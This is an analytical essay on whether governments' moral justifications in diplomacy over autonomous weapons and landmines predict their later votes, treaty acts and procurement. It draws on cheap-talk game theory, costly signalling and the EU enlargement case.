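# Do states' moral justifications in AI diplomacy predict what they later do?

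## What states say, what they do, and what would count as prediction

Governments that negotiate over weapons give some moral reasons for their positions, such as that a weapon kills civilians or that it hands a machine a decision that belongs to a person. They later buy and use weapons, vote on them, and join or leave treaties about them. Whether the moral reasons help predict these later acts is now a practical question in diplomacy over military artificial intelligence (AI), where states have produced many declarations but no treaty that limits autonomous weapons. US policy on landmines shows why prediction is difficult. In June 2022 the Biden administration announced new limits on antipersonnel landmines and justified them, in the White House's *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2022), by the harm that mines do to civilians, "including children, long after fighting has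 stopped". On 20 November 2024 the same administration announced that it would supply such mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *US landmine transfers contravene long standing policy* (2024).

The transfers plainly broke the 2022 policy, which forbade any export of American mines and any use outside the Korean peninsula (Mutalov, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, 2024). Whether they also went against the moral reason for the policy is less clear. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, argued that Ukraine needed help to slow the Russian advance and that these mines would destroy themselves, which partly answers the objection that mines cause harm long after the fighting. Anyone testing whether a statement predicted an act has to decide beforehand which acts the statement ruled out.

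### Moral reasons and other reasons

A state gives a moral justification when it publicly defends its position by appealing to right and wrong. Legal reasons appeal to existing law, security reasons to threats and military advantage, and economic reasons to cost, trade or industry. All of these appear in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

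Egypt gave a moral reason in 2023 when it told a UN committee that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill, according to the UN's account of the meeting. On this view, leaving the decision entirely to a machine is wrong even if the machine aims better than a soldier. Supporters of new rules often express this idea as a demand for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that requires people to keep enough understanding of a weapon's use of force and enough say over it.

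At a Geneva conference in November 2026, Russia gave the legal reason that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That law requires parties to an armed conflict to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. Russia also gave a security reason, citing its earlier paper arguing that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The other side gives security reasons too. The UN resolution quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) expresses concern about an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. States gave an economic reason in the 11 guiding principles they adopted in Geneva in 2019, one of which is that any measures should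 not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology.

A statement can use moral language without offering a moral justification. Lithuania's *Explanation of Vote* (2025) gives the country's reasons for abstaining on resolutions supporting the treaties that ban cluster munitions and landmines, both of which it had decided to leave. The statement deplores the suffering of civilians and reaffirms the treaties' humanitarian aims, but the reason it gives for leaving is that Lithuania could not accept "unilateral constraints that would undermine its self-defense". A researcher counting moral justifications would exclude this statement because its moral language does not support the decision, although a researcher counting moral words would include it.

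A state's public reason may also differ from its motive. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed state representatives from every UN regional group in confidence. They found that states weigh a range of considerations that they rarely voice in the multilateral debate. An insincere reason can still predict conduct if the states that give it tend to later act differently from those that don't.

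### Conduct that an observer can check

Conduct here means what a state does afterwards, and an observer can look for it in five places.

| Conduct | Where to find it | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | UN records, state by state | Little, but a vote costs little too |
| Ratification | Public treaty records, with dates | Whether the state had any use for the weapon |
| Withdrawal | Formal notice to the other parties | Quiet breaches by states that stay in |
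| Procurement | Budgets, contracts, ministry announcements | Secret programmes, and the software inside a weapon |
| Deployment | Battlefield reports, footage, debris | Whether a person approved the strike |

Votes are the easiest conduct to check. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the sponsors and votes for every disarmament proposal of that year's session. Votes are also the conduct most like talk, because General Assembly resolutions on weapons are not binding. A vote that matches a speech therefore adds little evidence beyond the speech.

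Treaty acts demand more of states. A state that has signed a treaty becomes legally bound by ratifying it; a state that did not sign can join by accession, as Finland did with the landmine ban in 2012. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland* page, Finland reported in 2015 that it had destroyed more than one million stockpiled mines, and in July 2025 it gave notice that it would leave. The treaty makes withdrawal unusually transparent because a departing state must explain its reasons in full to the other parties and the UN Security Council. It must then wait six months, or until the end of any armed conflict in which it is then engaged. In *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs gave the country's defence needs as the reason and declared continuing commitment to the treaty's humanitarian objectives.

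Outsiders can see procurement when a government chooses to disclose it. Lithuania's defence ministry had announced that it would open talks on buying or making mines once its withdrawal took effect, as LRT reported in *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Autonomous weapons are harder to trace, because the same drone may fly under remote control or pick its own targets, depending on software that outsiders cannot inspect. Deployment is even harder to trace. Activists quoted in the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) believe that drones able to strike independently have already been used in war, though not widely. Footage of a strike rarely shows who or what chose the target, so it does not settle the claim.

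### Where states speak

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1981 treaty with 128 parties, whose five protocols restrict particular weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on them (the CCW expert group). Decisions need consensus, so any state can block one. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of the November 2026 conference, the text still had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, but that by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The expert group now has until 2028 to draft a text, and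 states will decide its legal force later. A consensus text like this shows what the most reluctant government would accept, so it is poor evidence about any other government.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and every member state has a vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 version by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Support had barely changed by October 2026, when 163 states voted for the resolution in committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

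The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Convention, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel landmines. States that were willing to accept a ban wrote it outside the forums that require consensus. It had 164 parties in November 2024, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

In 2015 a different UN group of governmental experts, on cyber operations, agreed on voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

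The AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and later in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, have mainly produced non-binding declarations. Separate initiatives cover military uses, including the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, and a declaration that the United States drafted for like-minded states. Blanchard and Goussac judged most of the military outcomes too general to shape behaviour. In the plan from the 2024 military summit, participants affirmed that international law applies and otherwise committed only to further discussion. A pledge to keep talking is so hard to break that observers learn almost nothing when states keep it.

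### What it takes for words to predict

Suppose 200 states face a new rule and 100 of them will comply. If 80 of the compliers and 70 of the non-compliers use moral language about the rule, then 80 of the 150 states that use it will comply. An observer who hears a state use moral language can then estimate its chance of complying at about 53%, compared with 50% before hearing it. If only 20 of the non-compliers use moral language, 80 of the 100 states that use it will comply, and hearing it raises the estimate from 50% to 80%.

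How informative moral language is depends on the ratio between the share of compliers who use it and the share of non-compliers who do. An observer multiplies the starting odds of compliance by this ratio. In both cases 80% of compliers use moral language, but the ratio is 1.14 in the weak case and 4 in the strong one. Silence is also informative. A state that avoids moral language has a 40% chance of complying in the weak case and 20% in the strong one. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one state in ten would comply with a rule against a weapon that armies badly want, a state that uses moral language has only about a 31% chance of complying, even with the strong ratio.

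The same reasoning limits how much we can learn from near-unanimous votes. Suppose that half of the 177 states that voted in the 2023 committee will later live up to the resolution's aims. Even if all 13 that opposed or abstained fail to do so, a vote in favour raises a state's chance from 50% to no more than 54%. We can learn more from a divided vote. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems passed in committee by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. On the same assumptions, a vote in favour of that resolution could raise the chance to about 73%.

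A prediction must also specify a deadline and whose conduct it covers. Someone who trusted the American landmine statement of June 2022 would still have been right after two years but not after three. By December 2025 the government had changed, and the Department of War (2025) defended landmines in a memorandum as area-denial weapons, citing lethality and readiness. Whether this counts against the 2022 statement depends on whether the prediction is about the state or the administration.

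### Predicting is not causing

The 80% figure would be the same whether the moral statement changed what the state did or the state had intended to comply all along. Political scientists call the first possibility constraining and the second screening. Studies of treaties have tried to measure screening, in which the states that speak or sign are the ones that already meant to comply. The distinction doesn't matter to a defence planner guessing which neighbours will keep to a ban, but it does matter to a campaigner deciding whether to press a reluctant government into a moral declaration. If moral statements work only by screening, this pressure destroys their value as a predictor, because reluctant governments learn to make them and the share of non-compliers who do so rises towards the share of compliers who do.

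Moral condemnation of a weapon can also change how states behave without predicting which states will change. Human Rights Watch describes how the United States, while outside the Mine Ban Treaty, brought its policy closer to the treaty's terms in incremental steps over years. If the stigma against a weapon spreads to states that never condemned it, they will come to behave like the states that did, and a comparison between the two groups will miss the effect. The threat a state faces can also affect both what it says and what it does, since a state in little danger can easily condemn a weapon and do without it. A fair test therefore compares states under similar threat, or follows one state as the threat to it rises.

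### Three ways to mismeasure

Famous hypocrites are a bad sample, however vivid the examples. The ratio above requires four groups of states: those that used moral language and complied, those that used it and did not comply, those that complied without using it, and those that did neither. A list of hypocrites covers only the second group. A study of the landmine ban that looked only at the states that have left it would omit the great majority that stayed, and would find that moral language always fails because every state it examined had left.

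The opposite error is to count states that lack a weapon as though they had given it up. Suppose 100 states condemn a weapon and 60 of them could not obtain it. If 20 of the other 40 refrain, the condemners appear to comply 80% of the time, but the rate among those with a choice is 50%. The seven states that proposed treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons before the 2026 conference include Panama, which has had no standing army since 1990. Panama's restraint is little evidence of whether it would act on its arguments if it were tempted to buy such weapons. The test should therefore cover states that have the weapon or could soon get it.

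Coders who already know what a state did will interpret its statements in that light. Finland's commitment to humanitarian objectives looks like courtesy after its exit, but a coder in 2012 would have read the same sentence as conviction. The rules for reading statements should therefore be set before anyone looks at conduct. *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views* (Lewis, 2020) is a partial model. The Harvard Law School team included a statement only if the speaker at least appeared able, under international legal methods, to express the state's view. It stopped collecting in early September 2020, so later conduct could not influence the selection. The written statements under Albania's name are European Union texts with which Albania aligned itself, and a coder has to decide in advance whether a shared sentence counts as Albania's own. The compilation gathers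 views on law, so a study of moral reasons would have to sort the statements again.

There are three competing views of what such a test would find. Moral language may be cheap talk, as the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue. If so, states lose nothing by using it or by acting against it, and compliers and non-compliers use it at much the same rate. Moral language may instead constrain the states that use it, because a government that breaks its own stated principles is penalized for hypocrisy at home or abroad, and fear of that penalty changes what it does. Or it may reveal intentions the state already held, in which case it predicts conduct without changing it.

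## The case that moral language is cheap talk

Goldsmith and Posner (2002), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, argue that governments with no moral motives would still use moral language. They are replying to critics of the idea that states act only on power and self-interest. The critics argue that if every government cared only for its own interests, all of them would know it, so nobody would believe moral arguments or bother to make them. Because governments make such arguments all the time, the critics conclude that some of them must mean it. If Goldsmith and Posner are right, an observer can't infer governments' motives from how much moral language they use.

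### What amoral states gain from moral talk

Goldsmith and Posner argue that states use moral talk partly to deflect suspicion. Governments watch for signs that another state has hostile aims or an unstable political system. Instability matters because a government that may soon fall has little to gain from keeping a long-term bargain. A state that declines to condemn a cruel weapon when all the others do invites both suspicions, so its diplomats condemn it too.

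Moral talk also helps states coordinate. Suppose two neighbours fly surveillance drones over the same strait and want to avoid collisions. Either can fly low as long as the other flies high. One government announces that it will fly low and calls this responsible conduct. The other then flies high, because flying low too would endanger its own aircraft.

Goldsmith and Posner think this talk takes a moral and legal form because people already use the vocabulary of obligation in their disputes. A government can use words like "duty" and "breach" to tell others which acts it will object to without feeling bound by anything.

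In the strait, the drone announcement predicts conduct very well, but the word "responsible" adds nothing, since "we will fly low" would have predicted the same flights. But a state that wants to deflect suspicion has reason to make its moral statement whatever it plans to do. Most statements about dignity and human control in arms diplomacy look more like this second case, because a government that secretly wants a weapon benefits when others think it doesn't.

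### When free words carry information

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that a statement can be informative even if making it has no direct effect on what anyone gains or loses. Listeners act on what they hear, and their actions do affect gains and losses. When a listener's mistake would also hurt the speaker, the speaker has no reason to lie and the listener can believe the statement, which is why the drone announcement is credible.

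*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener who want partly the same thing. The speaker knows a fact that the listener doesn't, and the listener chooses an action that affects both of them. In the case of weapons, the fact might be how far a state will restrain itself, on a scale from 0 to 100. The listener wants its trust to match the true figure, while the state wants somewhat more trust than it deserves.

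Exact claims cannot stay credible in this situation. If listeners believed a state that announced 60, a state whose true position was 50 would announce 60 too. Listeners would learn to subtract ten points, and states would then add another ten. Vague claims can remain credible because the only exaggeration open to a state may be too large to be worth making.

Suppose listeners think a state's restraint is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100, and each state wants to look 10 points more restrained than it is. Two messages can then be credible, "below 30" and "above 30". Listeners who hear the lower message assume the middle of that band, 15, and those who hear the upper message assume 65. A state at 25 wants listeners to believe 35, which is 20 points from 15 and 30 points from 65, so it does better by truthfully sending the lower message. The line falls at 30 because a state there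 wants listeners to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

If states want to look only 5 points better than they are, their messages can credibly sort them into up to three bands. If they want to look 25 or more points better, no message is credible, because even the least restrained state would rather claim the upper band. Listeners can therefore learn from cheap talk only to the extent that they and the speaker want the same thing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, and the result stands.

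### A game in which every state speaks

Goldsmith and Posner's argument about suspicion concerns the extreme case, in which a state wants to look restrained whatever it intends. In this example, a state is either restrained, meaning that it will not use a certain weapon against its neighbour, or unrestrained. The state knows which it is, but the neighbour knows only that 60% of states like it are restrained. The state can condemn the weapon on moral grounds without reducing its own gains, and the neighbour then decides whether to trust the state or arm against it. The numbers below are what each side gains.

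| | Neighbour trusts | Neighbour arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained state | State 10, neighbour 5 | State 4, neighbour 0 |
| Unrestrained state | State 10, neighbour −5 | State 4, neighbour 0 |

Suppose the neighbour takes silence as a sign of guilt and thinks there is only a 20% chance that a silent state is restrained. Trusting a silent state would then give the neighbour 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3 on average. Arming gives it 0, so it arms, and the silent state gets 4.

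If both types issue the statement, the neighbour learns nothing from it, so its estimate that the state is restrained stays at 60%. Trusting the state then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, which beats 0, so the neighbour trusts it and the state gets 10. Neither type would gain by staying silent, since it would lose six points. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because all types behave alike and nobody can do better by changing course alone.

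The restrained state tells the truth and the unrestrained state lies, but the neighbour learns nothing from either because both use the same moral language. In the terms used earlier, the share of compliers who use moral language equals the share of non-compliers who do, so the ratio between them is 1. Stronger words wouldn't help the restrained state. If it found a phrase that made the neighbour more trusting, the unrestrained state would use the phrase too, since doing so has no downside. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant with the same problem. She wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, so the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability.

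Guzman (2006) attacks the assumption about silence in *The Promise of International Law*, a review of *The Limits of International Law*, the book in which Goldsmith and Posner set out the pooling argument at greater length. Guzman argues that if talk costs both types the same, nothing connects silence with bad intentions, and the colours of a national flag would work equally well as a signal. Part of the answer is that a refusal to condemn attacks on civilians already has a usual meaning, unlike a flag's colours. Farrell and Rabin observe that listeners start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

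Moral statements would still not help the neighbour if it drew no conclusion from silence. Its estimate would stay at 60% either way, so it would trust silent and speaking states equally. Reading silence as guilt does explain why states bother to speak at all.

Guzman also objects that international talk is far from free, since governments pay for litigation at the International Court of Justice and treaty talks take up the time of heads of state. This is true, but a burden that is equal for everyone does not make talk informative. If the statement took 2 points from both types, each would still get 8 by speaking and 4 by staying silent, so both would speak. If it took more than 6 from both, neither would. The neighbour learns something only when speaking takes more from the unrestrained state than from the restrained one. Guzman thinks this often happens, and political scientists call such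 a statement a costly signal.

Guzman's third objection is harder to answer. Goldsmith and Posner doubt that treaties among many states can produce real cooperation, so it is unclear why a state in a large forum should care about looking cooperative. The game assumes that trust is worth six points, which is reasonable between two neighbours when one may arm against the other. In a UN committee, few of the governments listening to a speech will act differently because of it, so the value of trust falls towards zero. The model therefore does not explain well why delegations in Geneva were still arguing over the verb "negotiate" after two in the morning.

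### What the view predicts about conduct

If moral language is cheap talk, states that use it may still behave better on the whole than states that don't, but the difference should disappear after accounting for interests and capability. These include how threatened a state is, whether it can buy or build the weapon, and what it would gain from using it.

Suppose there are 100 secure states and 100 threatened ones. Of the secure states, 80 condemn a weapon, and 90% refrain from it whether they condemned it or not. Of the threatened states, 20 condemn it, and 30% refrain whether they condemned it or not. Altogether, 78 of the 100 states that condemned the weapon refrain (72 secure and 6 threatened), against 42 of the 100 that did not (18 secure and 24 threatened). The speeches would therefore help predict restraint for someone who knew nothing else about these states, but not for someone who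 already knew which ones were threatened.

Similarly, most states obey most international law most of the time, but Eric Posner thinks this may show only that the rules require what states would do anyway. Scharf (2009), in *International Law in Crisis*, reports Posner's comparison with a society whose laws require people to eat every day and wear clothes in cold weather. The citizens would have an excellent record of compliance, but nobody could infer from it how much force the law had.

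The prediction can fail only if the analyst decides beforehand what a state's interests are. Otherwise, when a threatened state gives up a weapon, the analyst can always say that it must have had some interest in doing so. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2009), in *International Law Again, Part II*, complained that Posner's form of rational choice was too vague and general to tell readers very much, and that vagueness would matter most here. Measures of a state's threats, arms industry and alliances therefore have to come from data that predate its conduct. If threatened states that condemned a weapon then gave it up more often than equally threatened states that had said nothing, that would be evidence against the cheap-talk view.

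### States that refuse to make the statement

Real states, unlike those in the game, do not all send the same message. In January 2026 Stephen Miller, a White House deputy chief of staff, told CNN that the world is "governed by force", according to Axios' *Miller says no one would stop U.S. from seizing Greenland* (2026). Miller was discussing Venezuela, and in the same interview he refused to rule out military action against Greenland, a territory of Denmark, an American ally. Russia has openly opposed new rules on autonomous weapons for years. If leaving out moral language made a state look as bad as Goldsmith and Posner suppose, we would expect governments to avoid such candour.

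Support for declarations on military AI is also uneven. At a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, about a third of the countries attending agreed to a joint declaration, but the United States and China did not (Waldersee 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters). A commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) counted 40 endorsements, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document and more than 50 for the 2023 one. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later published a list of 45 endorsing states in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

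A rational-choice theorist can answer that silence does not harm every state equally. The state in the game loses six points when its neighbours arm, but a very powerful state may hardly notice. Suppose such a state gets 9 instead of 4 when its neighbours arm, and its voters like blunt talk enough to add 2 points for a refusal. It then gets 11 for refusing and 10 for making the moral statement, whether it is restrained or not. Miller gave much the same reason in the interview, saying "Nobody is going to fight the United States militarily over the future of Greenland" (Washington Examiner, *Stephen Miller goads panicked European allies*, 2026).

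The voters matter because a government speaks to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that having one audience present can change what a speaker can convey to another. In A Coruña the second audience was in Washington. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. A refusal to sign for that reason is weak evidence of what weapons a country means to buy, and neighbours who know the reason will not take it as a sign of guilt.

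Even Miller appealed to rights, asking in the same interview, "what right does Denmark have to assert control over Greenland?" This fits Goldsmith and Posner's claim that the language of obligation is useful to states that have no interest in being bound by it.

Refusing to make a moral statement can be rarer and far more informative than making one. Suppose that 60 of 100 states are restrained and all of them make the statement, while 10 of the 40 unrestrained states find it worthwhile to refuse. A statement then raises the listener's estimate that a state is restrained only from 60% to 67%, while a refusal lowers it to zero. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives theoretical support for taking unfriendly statements seriously. It models crises in which a threatened state can do more than fight or back down, for instance by arming or finding new allies. In that model, even an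 adversary's cheap talk can change what others believe about its intentions. A plausible reason is that a government that admits hostile aims gives its neighbours cause to arm, and would rarely do so by mistake.

Defenders of the cheap-talk view can accept this much, but they would add that an observer who knows which states are powerful and which want the weapon could have guessed who would refuse. On that reading, the refusals disprove the claim that every state makes the same statement, but they do not test the prediction about conduct.

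### Reasons that others can quote back

The other main objection comes from many legal scholars and from constructivists, who hold that states form their interests partly through shared rules and argument. They argue that giving a public reason changes what a government can defend later. A foreign minister who has condemned a weapon as an offense to human dignity cannot easily defend buying it on grounds of price. Critics will repeat the minister's words, and officials inside the government can use them against colleagues who want the weapon. If this happens often, moral language affects conduct even when the speaker was insincere.

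American landmine policy offers some support for this view. The administration had earlier objected to the lasting harm that mines cause. That objection evidently shaped its later defence of sending mines to Ukraine, when Austin gave an assurance that they would destroy themselves, but it didn't stop the transfer.

Guzman's example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq also supports both sides. The United States worked hard to win the Security Council's support, which suggests it did not think legal reasons were empty. But when it failed to get that support, it invaded anyway.

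Rational-choice scholars can reply that a new justification is usually easy to find. Moral vocabulary is broad enough that the same government can cite the suffering of civilians when it condemns a weapon and the defence of civilians when it supplies one. Limits on what officials may say therefore limit what they do only when no acceptable justification exists, or when the burden of producing one outweighs the benefit of the act.

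Outsiders seldom see the arguments inside governments that would help show whether that ever happens. Critics have called Goldsmith and Posner's case studies largely conjectural for this reason. Scharf, a law professor who had worked in the US State Department's legal office, sought better evidence by bringing together eight of the department's former chief lawyers in 2004 and questioning two more by email. To answer Posner's point about easy rules, Scharf asked them about the hardest cases, in which law and vital national interests were both at stake.

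Testimony like this can show that officials raised legal arguments and that others listened, but it is weaker evidence that the arguments changed a decision. The lawyers chose which crises to discuss, and Scharf concedes that they may remember events too favorably. People who spent their careers giving legal advice may also overrate its influence. The exercise also did not address moral reasons as such, and no State Department office has to clear a policy on moral grounds.

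Goldsmith and Posner's side can also accommodate the constructivist objection without giving up its method. If critics, courts or voters punish a government for contradicting its stated reasons, then the statement was not cheap talk, and the game should include a penalty for hypocrisy. With the numbers used here, an unrestrained state would stop making the moral statement only if it expected to lose more than six points when it broke its word.

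## The case that moral language binds the state that uses it

A penalty for hypocrisy has to come from someone, such as voters who turn against a leader for breaking a public promise or allies who trust the government's next promise less. Most research on these penalties concerns threats of war, where a leader who bluffs looks weak, so the findings need some adjustment before they apply to moral promises.

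### Paying now or paying later

After 1945 the United States had to convince its adversaries that it would fight for interests far from home. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the conceptual solution in the 1950s, which was that a state makes a commitment more credible by tying its own hands so that it can no longer easily back out. Schelling compared this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, so the other driver knows he will have to swerve.

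*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make others believe them. They can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, such as making a public commitment that voters will hold them to. Or they can sink costs by taking on an expense at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in how they affect a government's later choices. In a hypothetical case, a government wants others to believe it will never use a certain drone. It could spend 8 points on a centre that tests weapons for compliance with the law. This sunk cost can tell others something about the government, provided that a government planning to use the drone would not have spent the points. But it does not alter the later choice. If using the drone becomes worth 10 points, the government still gains 10 by using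 it, because the 8 are gone either way. A public promise, which ties the government's hands, can constrain that choice as well as inform others. It requires no spending when it is made, but if breaking it carries an expected penalty of 15 points, using the drone would leave the government 5 points worse off.

Real acts often both sink costs and tie hands. A state that destroys its mine stockpile pays for the destruction and would have to buy mines again if it changed its mind. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction to international institutions, which might influence states by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. For instance, long treaty talks are a sunk cost, and the legal exposure that follows ratification ties a state's hands.

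### When a state keeps its word

Whether a commitment binds a state depends on what the state would gain by breaking its word (g), what it would lose if others caught it (h), and the chance that they would (p). The state breaks its word when g is greater than p × h.

| Gain from breaking (g) | Chance of being caught (p) | Cost of being caught (h) | Expected penalty (p × h) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
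| 10 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Keeps its word |
| 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Breaks it |
| 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Breaks it |

A war in a neighboring country could double the gain, as in the second row. The chance of being caught could fall, as in the third row, if the promise concerns software that outsiders cannot inspect. In the pooling game, the expected penalty, p × h, would have to exceed six points before the unrestrained state stopped using moral language.

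A state is caught only if somebody sees the act and others agree that it contradicts the pledge. If outsiders have an 80% chance of noticing a deployment, but only a 25% chance of agreeing that it broke the pledge, p is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A vague pledge, such as one to use a weapon "responsibly", can push the 25% close to zero. At zero, no value of h will protect the pledge, because nothing the state does counts as breaking it.

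The threshold also shows how few states a promise may hold back. A state with nothing to gain from a weapon avoids it with or without a promise. With p = 0.5 and h = 30, a promise changes the conduct only of states whose gain lies between 0 and 15. Suppose 120 states have all made the promise, and their gains are spread evenly from −20 to 40. Forty would have refrained anyway, 30 refrain because of the promise, and 50 break it. An observer would count 70 compliers but couldn't tell which 30 complied because of the promise.

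The rule simplifies by treating a government as a single calculating actor. Officials who believe in a principle may feel ashamed of breaking it even if nobody finds out, and governments can misjudge all three quantities. They can also make a promise when g is tiny and discover years later that g has grown.

### How European governments talked themselves into enlargement

After communist rule collapsed in central and eastern Europe, countries there asked to join the European Community, which later became part of the European Union (EU). In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) tried to explain why the existing members agreed to admit them when most had reasons not to.

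Of the EU's twelve members at the time, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. Poorer members such as Spain, Portugal and Greece stood to lose farm and regional subsidies to the newcomers, whose combined output equalled about 3% of the EU's but whose farm production equalled 30%. The applicants couldn't force the members to admit them, because most did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the EU, while the region accounted on average for no more than 5% of the members' external trade. As this balance of power would suggest, the members first offered association agreements, beginning in December 1991, that opened some markets but gave the applicants no vote and no farm subsidies. Yet in June 1993 the members agreed in Copenhagen that the associated countries "shall become members", and in March 1998 they opened accession talks with five of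 them.

Schimmelfennig attributes the change to "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. It starts with an earlier commitment, which a government may have made sincerely or for show. The Community's founding treaty allowed any European state to apply, and for decades its leaders had spoken of a Europe that extended beyond the western half. During the Cold War, the Community did not have to act on these commitments to countries under Soviet control, because those countries could not apply.

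After 1989 the applicants and their supporters would have lost a debate about costs, so they argued that the applicants were European democracies, entitled to join under principles the Community had long professed. They publicized the gap between what members had said and what they were doing, which Schimmelfennig calls shaming. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, complained about leaders who made fine speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday. Hungary's foreign minister recalled that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons, despite the economic problems.

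The reluctant members had few good answers. They couldn't reject the ideal of a union of European democracies, because their own membership rested on it. They had no hope of discrediting the sincerity of Václav Havel, the Czech president and former dissident. They could truthfully object that the applicants were not ready, but nobody proposed to admit them at once. France invoked a competing value and argued that the Community should complete its own integration before it grew. This argument might have embarrassed Britain, whose government seemed to want a larger Community because it would be looser. It did not trouble Germany or the Commission, which had always wanted both integration and enlargement.

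Supporters also made a series of requests, each small or vague enough to be awkward to refuse, and accepting one made the next harder to refuse. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that officially supported their hopes of membership, although it continued to obstruct any such commitment by the Community as a whole. The Hungarian prime minister then said publicly that he trusted the French president's word, which made it harder for France to go back on it.

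None of this changed the opponents' minds. They stopped objecting openly and disputed the details instead, so at successive summits governments argued hard over minor trade concessions but hardly discussed the goal of accession. Schimmelfennig calls this entrapment, meaning that governments that had used the community's values for their own ends had to behave as if they believed in them.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, as Schimmelfennig acknowledges. Reliable records of what governments said in private were not available, and the main sign that opponents had been silenced is that they did not speak. A government may also stay silent because a distant goal does not yet require anything of it, and every member kept a veto over the final accession treaties. Even so, the pooling game does not cover this case, because it assumes that a state knows the consequences of its words when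 it speaks. The Community's members had used moral language for decades before anyone could hold them to it.

In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (2024), Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues asked whether moral language still binds the states that use it. Dimitrova finds this effect in the EU's decision to make Ukraine a candidate in June 2022, months after Russia's invasion. Supporters argued that Ukraine was defending European values and that the EU therefore owed it a path to membership. But fear of Russia also pushed governments toward that decision, so the case can't show what the argument achieved by itself. Sedelmeier collected cases in which EU and NATO members vetoed an applicant and found that most fit the theory of rhetorical action. The theory's accuracy depends on how strongly members feel bound by the community's norms.

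Lavenex offers a counterexample in which the same governments' treatment of non-European refugees has drifted away from their language about human rights, and that language has not entrapped them. One difference may be that refugees had no advocate among these governments comparable to Germany.

Arms diplomacy looks more like the refugee case than enlargement. Leuffen and colleagues regard enlargement as a most likely case for the theory, since it decides who belongs to the community. EU members valued their standing in a club that brought them large benefits. The CCW's parties belong to no such club, which keeps h low. Schimmelfennig adds that governments can use argument to evade a standard unless it is clear and consistent. States still dispute what "meaningful human control" means, which keeps p low.

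### Whether voters punish a broken word

In a democracy the penalty may come from voters, and survey experiments measure how they say they would react. Researchers usually give randomly assigned groups different versions of the same invented crisis. In one version the president stays out, and in another the president threatens to use force and then backs down. The country does not fight in either, so any extra disapproval in the second comes from the threat and the retreat. Political scientists call this extra disapproval the "audience cost".

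In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) embedded experiments of this kind in public opinion surveys and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. These costs were larger when the leader escalated further before backing down. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility or general incompetence.

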